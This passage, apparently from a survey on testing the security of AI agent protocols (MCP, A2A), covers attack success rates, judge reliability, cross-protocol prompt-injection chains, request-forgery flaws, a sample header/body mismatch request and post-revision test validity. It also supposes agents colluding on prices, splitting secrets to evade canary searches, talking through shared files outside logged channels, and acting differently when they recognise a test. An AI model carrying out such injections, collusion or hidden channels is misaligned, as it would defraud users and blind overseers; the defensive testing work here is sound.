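Finding a canary string at the attacker's address is the most convincing evidence that an attack succeeded, because a unique string is unlikely to get there by accident. But an exact search will miss the string if the agent translates, summarises or encodes the stolen text, so a search that finds nothing is less reliable evidence that the attack failed.

Checks of system state compare the accounts, files or messages before and after an attack. They miss whatever their author didn't anticipate, as with the calendar invitation. In the AgentDojo banking tests, Yin found that the official checks had missed 11 attacks, such as transfers to the attacker's account, and estimated the miss rate at 11 in 75.

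*MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate Android apps, uses a language-model judge only when the final state isn't enough to decide the outcome. A human expert re-labelled 76 such runs and agreed with the judge on 70. Han had a judge assess each of his 900 runs twice. The two verdicts matched on 806 runs, and a person decided the other 94. Owiredu-Ashley compared three judges with his rule-based oracle and found exact agreement on 86–97% of 188 runs. All three judges missed every chain of worsening actions, although the sample contained only three such chains.

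A judge with high accuracy can still produce a misleading ASR. Suppose a judge is right 95% of the time, for successes and failures alike, and 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed. The judge will recognise nine or ten of the successes but also count about 50 of the 990 failures as successes, so a true ASR of 1% is measured as 5.9%. As models become more resistant, false alarms make up more of the measured ASR. A judge's accuracy also doesn't carry over reliably from one test to another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that it varies with the attack and the model under attack, though the paper covers harmful text, not agents' actions.

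*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a program. A person approves a list of what the agent must check, what it may see and up to what date, and the program compares this list with the log of the agent's searches. In one test, the agent claimed that a page had never existed, without having opened it. Two judge models that saw only the question and the answer scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85, while GroundEval gave it 0. The test shows the value of the log, and a judge that had read it might also have caught the mistake. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports uneven gains from judges that look for missing evidence themselves.

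GroundEval contains no attacks, but its method would suit some protocol tests. In the Lisbon example, the list could forbid the booking agent from reading other customers' conversations, and the log would show whether it had. The test would miss any harm that the list didn't cover.

### Safety and usefulness

An assistant that refuses everything has an ASR of 0%, and one defence in the AgentDojo banking results published by Yin comes close to that. The last two columns below average the share of attacks that failed and the share of tasks completed, first with equal weights and then with the share of failed attacks weighted ten times as heavily.

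| Defence | ASR | Tasks completed | Equal weights | Security ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% | 91.2 | 94.9 |
| Prompt hardening | 1.9% | 87.7% | 92.9 | 97.2 |
| Gate and sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% | 89.6 | 97.7 |
| AgentDojo's tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% | 62.5 | 93.2 |

The tool filter ranks first on ASR alone, although the agent using it fails at three-quarters of its work. The gate and sandbox rank below having no defence when the weights are equal, but first when security is weighted tenfold. A bank and a restaurant guide could reasonably choose different weights, but they can't if a benchmark publishes only the composite score. Prompt hardening blocked every harmless task in Yin's own test but doesn't reduce usefulness here, so usefulness needs to be measured on the tasks that matter to the user.

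A composite score can also hide mistakes. Flynt multiplies a run's score by (1 − v)², where v is the rate at which the agent broke access rules. An otherwise perfect run with v at 25% scores 0.56, the same as a mediocre run with no violations. In one published example, the agent committed seven violations, yet its adjusted score of 0.230 is what the formula gives for zero violations. Readers can notice this discrepancy only because Flynt also published the parts of the score separately.

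### What a benchmark should report

The table below lists the minimum for a protocol benchmark. Its example extends the invented test in which a poisoned flight-search tool tries to steal a passport number.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Versions of the protocol, SDK, host and model, with all prompts and security settings |
| Attacker | Controls one tool description and gets one try |
| Trials | 100 different scenarios, one run each; the hostile text reached the model in all 100 |
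| Outcomes | 60 not attempted, 25 blocked by the host, 15 successful |
| Uncertainty | ASR 15%, with a 95% interval of 9–23% |
| Harm | 15 disclosures of a passport number, none reversible |
| Oracle | Search for a canary at the outside address; a person rechecked 50 trials, including failures |
| Usefulness | 92 of 100 harmless bookings completed, against 95 without the consent check |
| Comparison | The same trials with another protocol, or with none |
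| Records | A log of every message, tool call and decision |

Other researchers can use a benchmark's logs to correct its attack success rate. Shaw could re-score 258 attacks under a new definition without rerunning them because the harness had saved every tool call with its arguments. Yin lost the task-by-task logs for the gate and sandbox in the main banking test, so nobody can now tell how many of the unfinished tasks the gate blocked by mistake.

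## What do tests of one protocol miss when protocols and agents are combined?

A benchmark can report every item in that table and still cover only one protocol. The assistant that plans the Lisbon trip uses two: MCP to search and A2A to delegate. An attack can succeed against the combined system even if each protocol resists it when tested alone.

### How two safe halves can fail together

Suppose the assistant can read hotel reviews through an MCP server but can't spend money. To pay a deposit, it sends an A2A message to a payment agent, which is allowed to transfer up to 300 euros and takes orders only from the assistant. The assistant is therefore a bridge, a component that passes messages between two protocols. An attacker posts a review saying the hotel has changed banks and deposits should go to a new account, which belongs to the attacker.

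| Step | What happens | Which check applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The review reaches the assistant over MCP | The server is genuine and may supply reviews, so the check passes |
| 2 | The assistant's model copies the account number into a payment request | None, because neither protocol covers this step |
| 3 | The request reaches the payment agent over A2A | The sender is the assistant, so the check passes |
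| 4 | The payment agent sends 300 euros to the attacker | The amount is within the limit, so the check passes |

An MCP test of the assistant alone would record no unauthorised payments, because the assistant has no tool for making one. An A2A test might send the payment agent orders from strangers, and the agent would reject them all. Both tests would be accurate but miss the problem. Security researchers call the payment agent a confused deputy, meaning a program whose authority an outsider gets to use. Replacing the assistant's model with the obedient script described earlier would expose the problem, but only in a test that included the payment agent.

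Microsoft (2026) describes a real case of borrowed authority, which it calls AutoJack. AutoGen Studio, a program for building AI agents, runs on a developer's computer. It checked where connections to its MCP controls came from and trusted those from the same computer. If a browsing agent on that computer opened a hostile web page, the page's code inherited the computer's local identity and passed the check.

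### Five combined models

Zheng and Zhang searched for such failures by joining their formal models through a shared bridge. They built five combinations:

| Combination | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A tool protocol (MCP) and a delegation protocol (A2A) | An instruction hidden in a tool's output leads an agent on the other side to delegate too much authority |
| One tool server behind another | Planted text and login credentials pass along the chain, and the client ends up trusting a server it can't see |
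| A tool protocol and a capability protocol | An action that needs the user's consent takes a route with no consent step |
| A delegation protocol and a capability protocol | The two have conflicting rules about authority and about the lifetime of credentials |
| A delegation protocol across organisations | Delegated authority grows at the boundary because neither side verifies the other |

The five models contain 21 invariants, and the model checker found violations of 20. All five invariants in the model of chained servers failed. Zheng and Zhang call this pattern the most widely deployed, though they give no figures for its use. The only invariant that held concerns isolation between organisations. It held by construction, so the result reflects how they built the model more than how A2A behaves.

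The paper's introduction describes these as violations "across all protocol pairs", which is too broad. Five protocols form ten pairs, but only three of the models combine two different protocols. The other two connect a protocol to a copy of itself.

### Could an analysis of one protocol have found them?

According to Zheng and Zhang, analysing the protocols individually could not detect any of the 20 violations. This is partly true by definition, because their invariants use variables that describe the bridge, such as "bridge_compromised" and "credential_forwarded". A model of MCP alone has no bridge, so these invariants can't be written for it.

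Whether someone could have predicted the failures from the separate analyses is another matter. One of the invariants says that a compromised bridge must not give any agent on the other side more capabilities than it originally had. For MCP and A2A, it amounts to this:

```
bridge_compromised  ⇒  for every A2A agent X:
                           capabilities[X] ⊆ original_caps[X]
```

If A2A guaranteed the second half of this formula whatever messages arrived, the whole invariant would hold with any bridge, and an analyst could establish that by studying A2A alone. But A2A makes no such guarantee, and MCP's reference SDK doesn't sanitise tool outputs. Zheng and Zhang had already found both gaps by studying each protocol alone, and the combined model connects them.

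The combined model shows that an attacker who controls only a tool's output could exploit the A2A gap. A developer might otherwise dismiss the gap because exploiting it seems to require a dishonest agent.

The paper's principle of composition safety is a stronger claim, that security properties can hold for each protocol separately but break when the protocols are combined. To demonstrate this, researchers would have to repair both models until each passed its own checks, then join them and run the model checker again. Any violations it then found would be due to the combination.

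The payment example would be one of them, but checking the invariant above would not detect it. The payment agent was always allowed to transfer 300 euros, so nobody gains a capability and the invariant still holds when the attacker takes the money.

Another of their rules comes closer. It requires that a design gap in one protocol not correlate with changes in the other. Testers could check something similar by running the whole system twice, once with an honest review and once with the false one, and comparing the payment requests. If the account number differs between the two runs, text written by a stranger has changed where the money goes.

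Reviews should be able to influence which hotel the assistant picks, so the test has to specify which parts of the request must stay the same. A real model's output may also vary between runs for unrelated reasons, so testers would need many pairs of runs or a script in place of the model. An ordinary invariant describes a single state, so to compare two runs, a model checker needs a formal model that contains two copies of the system.

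### Evidence from real systems

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, names attacks that enter through one protocol and do damage through another. It presents three scenarios. In the first, an attacker moves from MCP to A2A by exploiting one agent's trust in another. In the second, a malicious agent impersonates an honest one over A2A and gains access to MCP tools. In the third, a chain of prompt injections lets text from one protocol change behaviour in the other.

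*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) describes a longer chain. An injected instruction makes an agent call an MCP tool against an internal service. The agent then delegates a task to a second agent, which inherits the first one's trust and negotiates with an outside service under the first one's identity. The paper is an independent researcher's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it does not test this chain. Its scanner, mcp-safeguard, looks for flaws in individual MCP servers, and Syed had tried it only on test servers built to contain such flaws.

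Since then, several organisations have fixed flaws that Syed reported. *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, presents them as cases of protocol pivoting, in which one agent passes a hostile instruction to another. The public record of the most serious one describes something narrower. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), the flaw is in Google's MCP Toolbox and works like this:

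1. An attacker, or hostile text that an agent has read, supplies a specially written path to one of the toolbox's tools.
2. The toolbox sends a web request using that path.
3. The reply redirects the request to another address, which may be inside the company's network.
4. The toolbox follows the redirect without checking the address.

This is server-side request forgery, the web flaw that Li and colleagues adapted into an attack on A2A agents. Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10. The flaw could be the first step in a cross-protocol attack, but neither A2A nor a second agent appears in the record, so the record isn't evidence that anyone completed one.

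The other cases look similar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang all fixed request forgery in their MCP servers. JPMorgan's server had one tool that fetched content only from approved domains and another that fetched any address it received. Syed also says that five US federal government MCP servers still have open findings.

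Syed predicted in May that unrelated teams would make the same mistake if the problem was structural, and he regards the five fixes as confirmation. They show that the mistake isn't confined to one company's code, but nobody can tell whether it is common without knowing how many servers he examined. The fixes also concern how individual servers handle web addresses, so they can't confirm that trust between protocols is the underlying problem.

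According to the iXBT article, Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection. He is right about how the attack starts, but the name is still useful if it leads testers to follow an injected instruction past the first agent. A prompt-injection benchmark that stops at the first agent records what the model did, but can't show what authority the attack would have gained from the next agent.

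Another flaw in Google's toolbox can send credentials to the wrong server. OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* describes a tool for fetching pages of healthcare records that accepts any web address. The underlying software attaches the user's access token to every request, whichever server receives it, so an attacker who supplies the address of their own server gets the token. A test that sent the tool only to the genuine healthcare service would miss the flaw, because that service is supposed to receive the token.

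### Why a bridge cannot strengthen a weak link

Routing a poorly protected connection through a bridge to a better protected one doesn't necessarily make it safe. If messages reach the bridge over a link with no signatures or encryption, the bridge can't verify who sent them or whether they were changed on the way, even if it forwards them over a link that has both.

| Property | On the weak link | What the strong link proves |
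|---|---|---|
| Identity | Anyone could have sent the message | The bridge sent it |
| Integrity | Someone could have altered it | Nobody altered it after the bridge |
| Secrecy | Others could have read it | Nobody read it after the bridge |
| No duplicates | One order may have arrived twice | The bridge sent two orders, each of them once |
| Consent | Nothing shows that the user agreed | The bridge was allowed to make the request |

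As the row on duplicates shows, the Lisbon user could end up with two flight tickets even if the airline's agent rejects repeated messages. If the bridge gives each incoming message a new identifier, a second copy of an order looks like a new order to the airline's agent.

Guarantees can also disappear in the other direction. A digital signature covers the exact content of a message, so it no longer matches once the bridge translates the message into another protocol's format. The bridge can attach the signed original, but the recipient then has to understand both protocols and check that the translation is faithful. The bridge can also read everything it translates, so messages don't stay encrypted all the way from the original sender to the final recipient. Du and colleagues acknowledge this kind of loss in ProtocolRouter's bridges.

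*Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (March 2026) argues that every production system that bridges MCP, A2A or FIPA-ACL (an older language for software agents) creates a translation boundary, and that no existing framework examines the security of these boundaries. Zheng and Zhang, whose combined models appeared the same month, also found that no protocol they studied sets security rules for bridges.

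One remedy is to send the user's permission with the request in a form that the bridge can't broaden. Zou and colleagues propose signed credentials that can only become narrower at each handover, so a later agent can't mistakenly add authority that an earlier one withheld. The credential would show the payment agent that the user had approved a hotel deposit of up to 300 euros, whatever the assistant asked for.

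It would still pay the attacker, because the false request is for a hotel deposit of 300 euros. The credential would also have to name the hotel's account, and the account number would have to come from a more reliable source than a review. A bridge can help by rejecting or labelling text from unknown sources, but it can't supply evidence that the first link never provided.

### More servers, more combinations

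The number of possible chains rises quickly as developers connect more tools. *MCP Poses Security Risks* reports that Golan Yosef of Pynt assessed more than 280 popular MCP servers and found that the risk rose from 9% with one server to 92% with ten. Pynt sells security products, and the figures describe exposure rather than successful attacks.

The increase is larger than it would be if each server simply added a separate 9% risk, since ten such servers would give a total of 61%. Combinations could account for the difference. Suppose that 30% of servers bring in text from strangers, that 30% can take a harmful action, and that the two properties are independent. An attack needs both, but two different servers can supply them:

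```
one server:    0.3 × 0.3       = 9%
ten servers:   (1 − 0.7^10)²   ≈ 94%
```

These shares are invented, and Yosef may have reached his figures differently, but the example shows why testing ten servers one at a time can mislead. Most of the servers would pass, yet almost every set of ten would contain everything needed for an attack. The attack success rate that Maloyan and Namiot measured also rose with the number of servers, though they had no comparison without MCP.

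### How instructions spread between agents

An agent that follows a hostile instruction may also pass it on. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack called agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent hides instructions among ordinary messages in an A2A conversation. The attack relies on the victim agent's memory of recent messages, so a benchmark that sends only one message per trial could miss it.

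How far an instruction spreads depends on the rules of the system as well as on the model. Suppose that each compromised agent forwards a hostile message to k others, and that each recipient obeys and forwards it with probability p. On average, one compromised agent then compromises k × p more. With p at 20%, the outcome depends on how many agents each one may contact:

| Agents contacted | New victims per compromised agent | Expected new victims in the fifth round |
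|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 10.5 |

The attack success rate per message is 20% in both rows, but the instruction soon dies out in one system and keeps spreading in the other. A test with two agents would give the same result for both systems. The calculation assumes that there are always new agents to reach and that they respond independently. If they all run the same model, a message that works on one may work on nearly all of them. An average of 20% could then mean that one message in five compromises the whole system and the rest do nothing.

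Researchers could measure this by keeping the models, tasks and planted text the same and changing only who may write to whom. They might compare a system in which any agent can contact any other with one in which all messages go through a coordinator. A compromised coordinator might spread an instruction more widely, so the experiment should start the attack in different places. In a small experiment of this kind, Maloyan and Namiot varied the rule for moving data between MCP servers, which cut attacks but left more tasks unfinished.

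### Harm that no single agent causes

Some failures happen without an attacker. Suppose a hotel has 60 rooms and 100 assistants are each trying to book one for the same night. The hotel's agent lets each assistant hold three rooms at no charge while its user decides. The first 20 assistants take all 60 rooms, and the other 80 report that the hotel is full. Once the first 20 users each keep one room, the other 40 are released, but by then many of the remaining 80 users may have booked elsewhere.

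Every assistant behaved sensibly and every message was valid. If the hotel allowed only one hold per assistant, 60 users would get a room on the first attempt. The models would be the same, so the improvement would come entirely from the limit on holds. An experiment with real models would also show whether the models got around the limit, for example by sending several requests under different names.

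Collusion is harder to detect because each agent's behaviour can look normal on its own. If two hotel agents see each other's offers, they might settle on a high price without discussing it. Testers could run the same agents with sealed offers and compare the prices. Agents might also split a secret, with one sending the first half of a passport number and another sending the rest. A search for the complete canary string would then find nothing in either agent's messages.

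Requests can also loop endlessly in combined systems. A2A agents could stop a loop by counting how many times a request has been passed on, but this works only if every bridge copies the count into the other protocol. If a bridge drops the count, a request that keeps circling between MCP and A2A looks like a series of new requests, each of which finishes normally.

### Messages outside the protocol

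Agents may also communicate outside any protocol. For example, two agents on the same computer could leave each other instructions in a shared file without sending any A2A or MCP message.

A test that records only A2A or MCP messages misses traffic like this, so both protocols could pass while it continued. To find such channels, testers have to log everything agents can write to and read from, including shared files and network connections. They can also give each agent its own canary string and search for it in what the other agents read.

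## How long does a result stay valid, and does it predict real failures?

A test result applies to the versions tested, and protocols can change quickly. For example, the MCP revision of 28 July 2026 removed features that earlier attacks relied on and added others that need new tests.

### What changed in July 2026

An MCP client and server used to begin with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and on the features each supported. A session identifier could then link their later messages. The changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) reports that both were removed. Each request now carries its own version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it without stored data from earlier messages. A server that needs to keep something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, gives the client a label to pass back in a later call.

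Servers can also no longer send requests of their own. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) explains that a server could previously ask the user a question while the original call stayed open. Now it can ask only in its reply to a call.

The login rules are also stricter. A client must check which authorisation server issued a response, store its credentials separately for each authorisation server, and not reuse them with another.

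Three features are deprecated: sampling, logging, and roots, which tell a server which folders it may use. They will keep working for at least twelve months, so none can be removed before 28 July 2027.

A less prominent change affects the duplicate flight ticket from the Lisbon example. Clients could previously resume a streamed reply after a broken connection. Under the new rules, the reply is lost, and the client must send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. If the connection drops just after the airline sells the ticket, the client will order a second one, and the new identifier won't show that the order is a repeat. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires the server to treat the broken stream as a cancellation, but that doesn't help if the sale has already gone through.

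### Which older tests still apply

| Test | Status for the new version | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a tool description | Still applies | The model still reads descriptions |
| DNS rebinding against a local server | Still applies, with a new opening message | Servers must still check where a connection comes from |
| Use of a stolen session identifier | Obsolete | The protocol has no sessions |
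| Unprompted sampling request from a server | Obsolete | Servers can't start requests |
| Hostile text inside a sampling request | Needs rewriting | The request now arrives inside a reply |
| Tampering with state that the client holds | New | Servers can now hand their state to the client |
| Different tool names in header and body | New | Gateways may read only the header |
| Cached reply shown to the wrong user | New | Replies now state who may share them |

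An outdated test can give a wrong answer without any visible error. If an old test begins with a handshake, a server that supports only the new version rejects it, and a harness that doesn't check for the rejection records every later attack as failed. A test that uses a stolen session identifier can make the opposite mistake. New servers should ignore the identifier, so an otherwise valid request succeeds and the test reports a session hijacking that didn't happen.

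Even a test that still applies may need adjusting. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a server replaced a harmless tool description with a hostile one. Servers now specify how long a client may keep its copy of the tool list. If the tester's malicious server sets that time to an hour and the trial lasts five minutes, the client may never fetch the hostile description, and the attack will fail for a reason unrelated to the client's defences.

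Older results also remain relevant while software supports both versions. GitHub (2026) reports that all the SDKs in MCP's top support tier kept backward compatibility. A client that supports both versions may try the new one first and fall back to the old one if it gets an error it doesn't recognise. A hostile server could send such an error to make the client use the older version. Testers should therefore force the fallback on any client that allows it and rerun the older attacks.

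### Headers, bodies and client-held state

Every MCP request sent over the web now repeats the name of the tool in a header, so that a gateway can route or block the request without reading the whole message. Suppose a company's gateway allows the assistant to search for flights but not to buy them. An attacker could try this:

```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_flights

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
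 "params": {"name": "buy_ticket", "arguments": {"flight": "X123"}}}
```

The example leaves out the required metadata. The gateway treats the request as a search, but a server that reads only the body sells a ticket. The specification requires servers to reject requests with this mismatch.

Official SDKs have had related bugs in handling the header that gives the protocol version. In May 2026, *Validate MCP-Protocol-Version header in StreamableHTTPTransport* (koic, 2026) fixed the Ruby SDK, which had not read the header and accepted values such as "not-a-version". A month later, he-yufeng (2026) proposed a fix for the Go SDK, which, during the old handshake, accepted a header that contradicted the body.

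Storing state on the client brings a different risk. Suppose the flight server needs the user's approval for a fare of 240 euros. It can put the flight and the fare in a block of text, send this to the client with the question, and keep no record of the booking while it waits for the client to return both the answer and the block. A dishonest client could change the fare to 24 euros. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore tells servers to treat the returned block as if an attacker had written it. The table lists five tests based on that document's rules and shows whether the official test suite has a matching check, according to the coverage list in mcpkit's *Conformance Coverage*.

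| What the tester does | What the specification says | Official check |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the fare | Servers MUST reject it if the state affects access or business logic | Yes |
| Returns the block from another user's account | Servers SHOULD reject it | No |
| Returns it after it has expired | Servers SHOULD reject it | No |
| Attaches it to a different call | Servers SHOULD reject it | No |
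| Returns it twice | Servers MUST prevent this if the state is for one use only | No |

The suite leaves out the middle three rows because it treats the contents of the block as internal to the server. But a tester with two accounts could check the second row from outside by seeing whether the server accepts one customer's approval from the other. The last row is harder to check with a general suite, because only some servers need single use and the suite has no way to identify them. The tester of a particular booking system does know whether it needs single use, and should try to buy two tickets with one approval.

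The result may depend on the SDK. According to Model Context Protocol's *request_state*, the Python SDK can seal the block before sending it and verify it when it comes back. A server that uses custom code for this could fail under the same specification.

### What became of sampling

Sampling lets a server use the host's language model. Maloyan and Namiot objected that it also let the server pass off its own text as the user's.

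The July revision lets a server send a sampling request only in its reply to a tool call or to a request for a resource or a prompt, and only if the client has declared that it supports sampling. This prevents unprompted requests but doesn't clearly fix the flaw that Maloyan and Namiot described, because the specification's own example still shows a sampling request in which the server supplies a message with the role "user". Testers still have to check each host to see whether it warns the user about the source of the text.

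Deprecating sampling will probably have a larger effect, because it removes the feature. The changelog recommends that servers call a model provider directly, which keeps their text out of the host's model. The attack success rate for sampling may then fall to zero because hosts have dropped the feature, and testers should report such trials as "not applicable" rather than as successful defences.

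### Pinning versions and rerunning tests

To keep a result interpretable, testers record and fix ("pin") the exact versions of the specification, SDK, host, model and test suite. When one of these changes, they rerun the same cases to find anything that used to work and has stopped working, which is called regression testing.

Pinning the specification takes some care when an SDK supports several versions. The TypeScript SDK can negotiate the version automatically, but the Model Context Protocol project warns in the SDK's documentation that the extra exchange changes recorded logs. The project recommends against making automatic negotiation the default for tools that depend on identical records.

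When testers rerun a benchmark, they should compare individual cases as well as totals. Suppose 30 of 200 attacks succeed before an update and 30 succeed afterwards. The attack success rate is 15% both times, but 12 attacks may have stopped working while 12 others started working. If the system includes a language model, some of these changes will be due to chance, so testers should repeat the 24 changed cases several times before attributing the changes to the update.

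If the SDK and the model change together, the tester needs four runs, one for each combination of old and new, to separate their effects. Researchers could measure the effect of a protocol change by using an SDK that supports both versions of MCP and running the same model and attacks first under the November 2025 rules and then under those of July 2026. This would avoid much of the uncertainty in comparisons such as A2A with ANP, where the SDK changes along with the protocol.

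Model Context Protocol's *MCP Conformance Test Framework* (2025) describes how MCP's official suite catches regressions. Developers list the tests they expect to fail. The automated build then stops if any other test fails or if a listed test starts to pass, which forces developers to keep the list current.

The drawback is that a successful build can hide a known weakness. Version 0.1.15 of the suite added three tests that an SDK still in development did not pass, and *chore(deps): bump @modelcontextprotocol/conformance to 0.1.15* (felixweinberger, 2026) put all three on the list. One tests protection against DNS rebinding. Listing it was reasonable during development, but anyone relying on the build would have to read the list to learn that the protection was missing.

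### What the official test suites check

A conformance suite tests whether software follows the specification. The MCP project maintains one in a public repository, and Carleton, an Anthropic engineer who leads the testing effort, describes how it works across SDKs in *One Spec, Ten SDKs, Zero Excuses*. The suite doesn't use a language model. It tests a server by acting as a client, sending requests and checking the replies, and it tests a client by acting as the server.

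The suite had to be reorganised for the July revision. Of the 51 server tests covered in felixweinberger (2026), *feat: version-aware Connection abstraction for server scenarios*, a change proposed in May, 20 apply to both the November 2025 version and the new one, 12 only to the November version, and 19 only to the new one. The proposal also notes that some tests meant to cover the new version always opened with the old handshake, so they could pass only because the sample server supported both versions. Some older tests still had no replacement, including two that check the format of questions a server puts to the user.

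Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* requires a test before a proposal that changes visible protocol behaviour can become final. The proposal's sponsor must list every MUST and SHOULD in it and, for each one, either name a check or explain why there is none. The rule doesn't apply to proposals finalised earlier, and it doesn't require security tests beyond the proposal's own requirements.

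The mcpkit page lists 159 requirements from 12 proposals. The suite checks 79 of them, lacks checks for two, and excludes 78. Eighteen of the exclusions no longer matter because the requirement moved to an extension or a later change made it unnecessary. Most of the others concern behaviour that the suite can't detect because it observes only messages. For example, it doesn't test whether a server stops work after a cancellation, which matters for the duplicate ticket.

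Carleton says the suite improves security by simulating attacks, and some of its checks do simulate them. Six cover the authorisation server's identity, three cover reused credentials, one covers tampered state, and several cover mismatched headers. The rest mostly test whether messages have the right form. None tests whether a model follows a poisoned tool description, because no rule in the specification could require a model to resist one.

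SDK developers have a strong reason to pass the tests. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* requires a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second, and a working group can demote an SDK whose tests fail for four weeks. However, the pass rate excludes pending tests, disputed tests and tests of extensions.

*Conformance evidence*, published with an MCP package written in Elixir, reports that the developers ran a fixed version of the suite against a release of the package in August 2026. For the July specification, the suite selected 50 tests and scored 37, all of which passed. Of the 13 unscored tests, nine failed because they cover Tasks, an extension the package doesn't offer. Reporting only "100%" would be correct but would hide how many tests counted.

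The same record shows that repeated runs of the same software can give different results even when no language model is involved. An earlier release failed two of 80 checks in one full run, although both of the tests involved passed when run alone. The cause was an intermittent timing problem. The developers fixed it and then completed ten full runs in a row without a failure.

A2A has two official test kits. The Technology Compatibility Kit runs against a live server. *a2a elixir*, an independent A2A library, lists the kit's test categories as mandatory, capabilities, quality and features. None is specifically about security, though the mandatory tests may include security rules. The A2A project's documentation describes the kit as testing version 0.3.0, so tests run with that edition would need to be rerun for version 1.0. The other kit, A2A's *ITK* (2026), from May, checks whether different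 SDKs and versions can work together.

Operators of A2A agents can also use *a2a-compliance*, an independent tool that probes running agents for request forgery, weak encryption settings and DNS rebinding. It recommends that people who write SDKs use the official kit.

### Government guidance ages too

The NSA guidance on MCP appeared in May 2026, two months before the protocol's July revision. It gives advice on design and adoption and calls for robust validation tools, but it doesn't include a standard test. One of its main criticisms was that MCP let servers make requests of clients, reversing the usual pattern. The July revision largely removed that feature. The NSA's warnings about hijacked sessions are also partly out of date, though attackers can still steal login tokens.

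Other criticisms remain valid. The NSA objected that many implementations omit authentication, and the new specification still only recommends it. MCP also doesn't enforce idempotency, which matters more under the new rule on broken connections. After July, a developer would therefore have to check each point of the guidance against the new specification rather than discard the guidance, just as testers have to check each old test.

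### Do benchmarks find the flaws that real systems have?

The best evidence would come from a study that scored many systems on a benchmark and then recorded which of them attackers compromised. Nobody appears to have published one for agent protocols. With the available data, we can only compare the kinds of weakness that benchmarks test with the kinds that researchers report in real software.

Most attack benchmarks for MCP, including the toolkit by Guo and colleagues, focus on text that misleads a model, while the vulnerabilities researchers have disclosed are mostly ordinary software flaws. Examples include the unchecked tool inputs that Sun, Kang and colleagues found, the request forgery that Syed reported and the start-up commands in the OX Security dispute.

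The NSA's six examples of security problems are more evenly divided. The WhatsApp demonstration and tool outputs that another agent mistakes for instructions both depend on misleading a model. Two more are failures to check input, including the flaw in MCP Inspector. The other two are excessive access to GitHub repositories and confusion between tools with similar names. The NSA chose these cases as illustrations, so their proportions don't indicate how common each problem is.

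Vulnerability catalogues are also a poor guide to how often attacks occur. They list flaws that a developer can repair in a named product. A tool description that deceives a model may not exploit any faulty code, so a successful attack of this kind might never be listed. Automated scanners add to the bias because they report what they were built to find. The rarity of prompt injection in these catalogues is therefore weak evidence that it is rare in practice.

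Benchmark results match real failures more closely for particular weaknesses. Li and colleagues included request forgery among their A2A attacks, and Syed found the same flaw in several organisations' MCP servers. The benchmark identified a mistake that real developers make, but the 100% success rate on one sample application could not predict how many developers had made it.

Researchers could test whether a benchmark predicts real failures by using flaws that developers have already fixed. They would run it on the last vulnerable version and the first repaired version of each product, using only flaws disclosed after the benchmark was finished. If the benchmark reported a problem in 40 of 50 vulnerable versions but also in 38 of the 50 repaired versions, it would be reacting to something other than the flaw. The repaired flaw in MCP Inspector would be a suitable case for a pilot.

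### Softer targets than real products

Researchers often attack sample applications because they are free, legal to attack and easy to reset. Developers write these samples to show how a protocol works and usually leave out the monitoring, spending limits and network rules that a company would add. High attack success rates on a sample may therefore overstate the danger to a well-run product.

But real systems aren't always better protected than sample applications. The NSA notes that many popular MCP servers no longer have active maintainers. Finished products also differ widely, as Yang and colleagues found when they attacked Claude Desktop and Cursor. No protocol study appears to have run the same attacks on a sample application and on a hardened version of it. Such a comparison would show how well results from the sample predict results from the hardened version.

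### Tests that end up in training data

Researchers usually publish their benchmark attacks so that others can check them. Developers may then train models on those attacks, deliberately or by accident, and a model may learn to refuse them without becoming safer against new ones. The network-protocol tests by Miao and colleagues carry this risk. Nobody seems to have measured this effect for MCP or A2A.

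One way to measure it is to write new cases of the same attack types, then give the original and new cases to two models, one trained before the benchmark appeared and one trained after. The attack success rates below are invented.

| | Published cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained before publication | 50% | 52% |
| Model trained after publication | 10% | 30% |

The newer model does better on both sets, so it is probably safer in general. But its advantage is 40 points on the published cases and only 22 on the new ones. The older model scores about the same on both sets, so the new cases are unlikely to be harder. The newer model's larger advantage on the published cases more likely comes from exposure to them. A single pair of models would still be weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways.

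### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would for a real user, or take risks because it assumes nothing is real. Protocol benchmarks contain many possible clues, such as tools with "test" in their names, invented companies and passport numbers made of repeated digits. The cloaked agent in the A2A benchmark labelled its own data as fabricated. No published study appears to show whether such clues change a model's behaviour over MCP or A2A.

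Testers could run each attack twice, once with obvious clues that it is a test and once with realistic names, addresses and conversation histories, while keeping the hostile instruction the same. A difference in the attack success rate would show that the clues matter, but finding none would be less informative, since the model might recognise both versions as tests. Asking the model whether it suspects a test is a weaker check, because the question may raise the suspicion.

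This problem affects only results that depend on a model's behaviour. A model checker, a conformance suite or the obedient script described earlier gives the same result whether or not the setting looks artificial. For example, a flight server that accepts one customer's approval from another customer's account has a flaw regardless of whether a language model detects the test.
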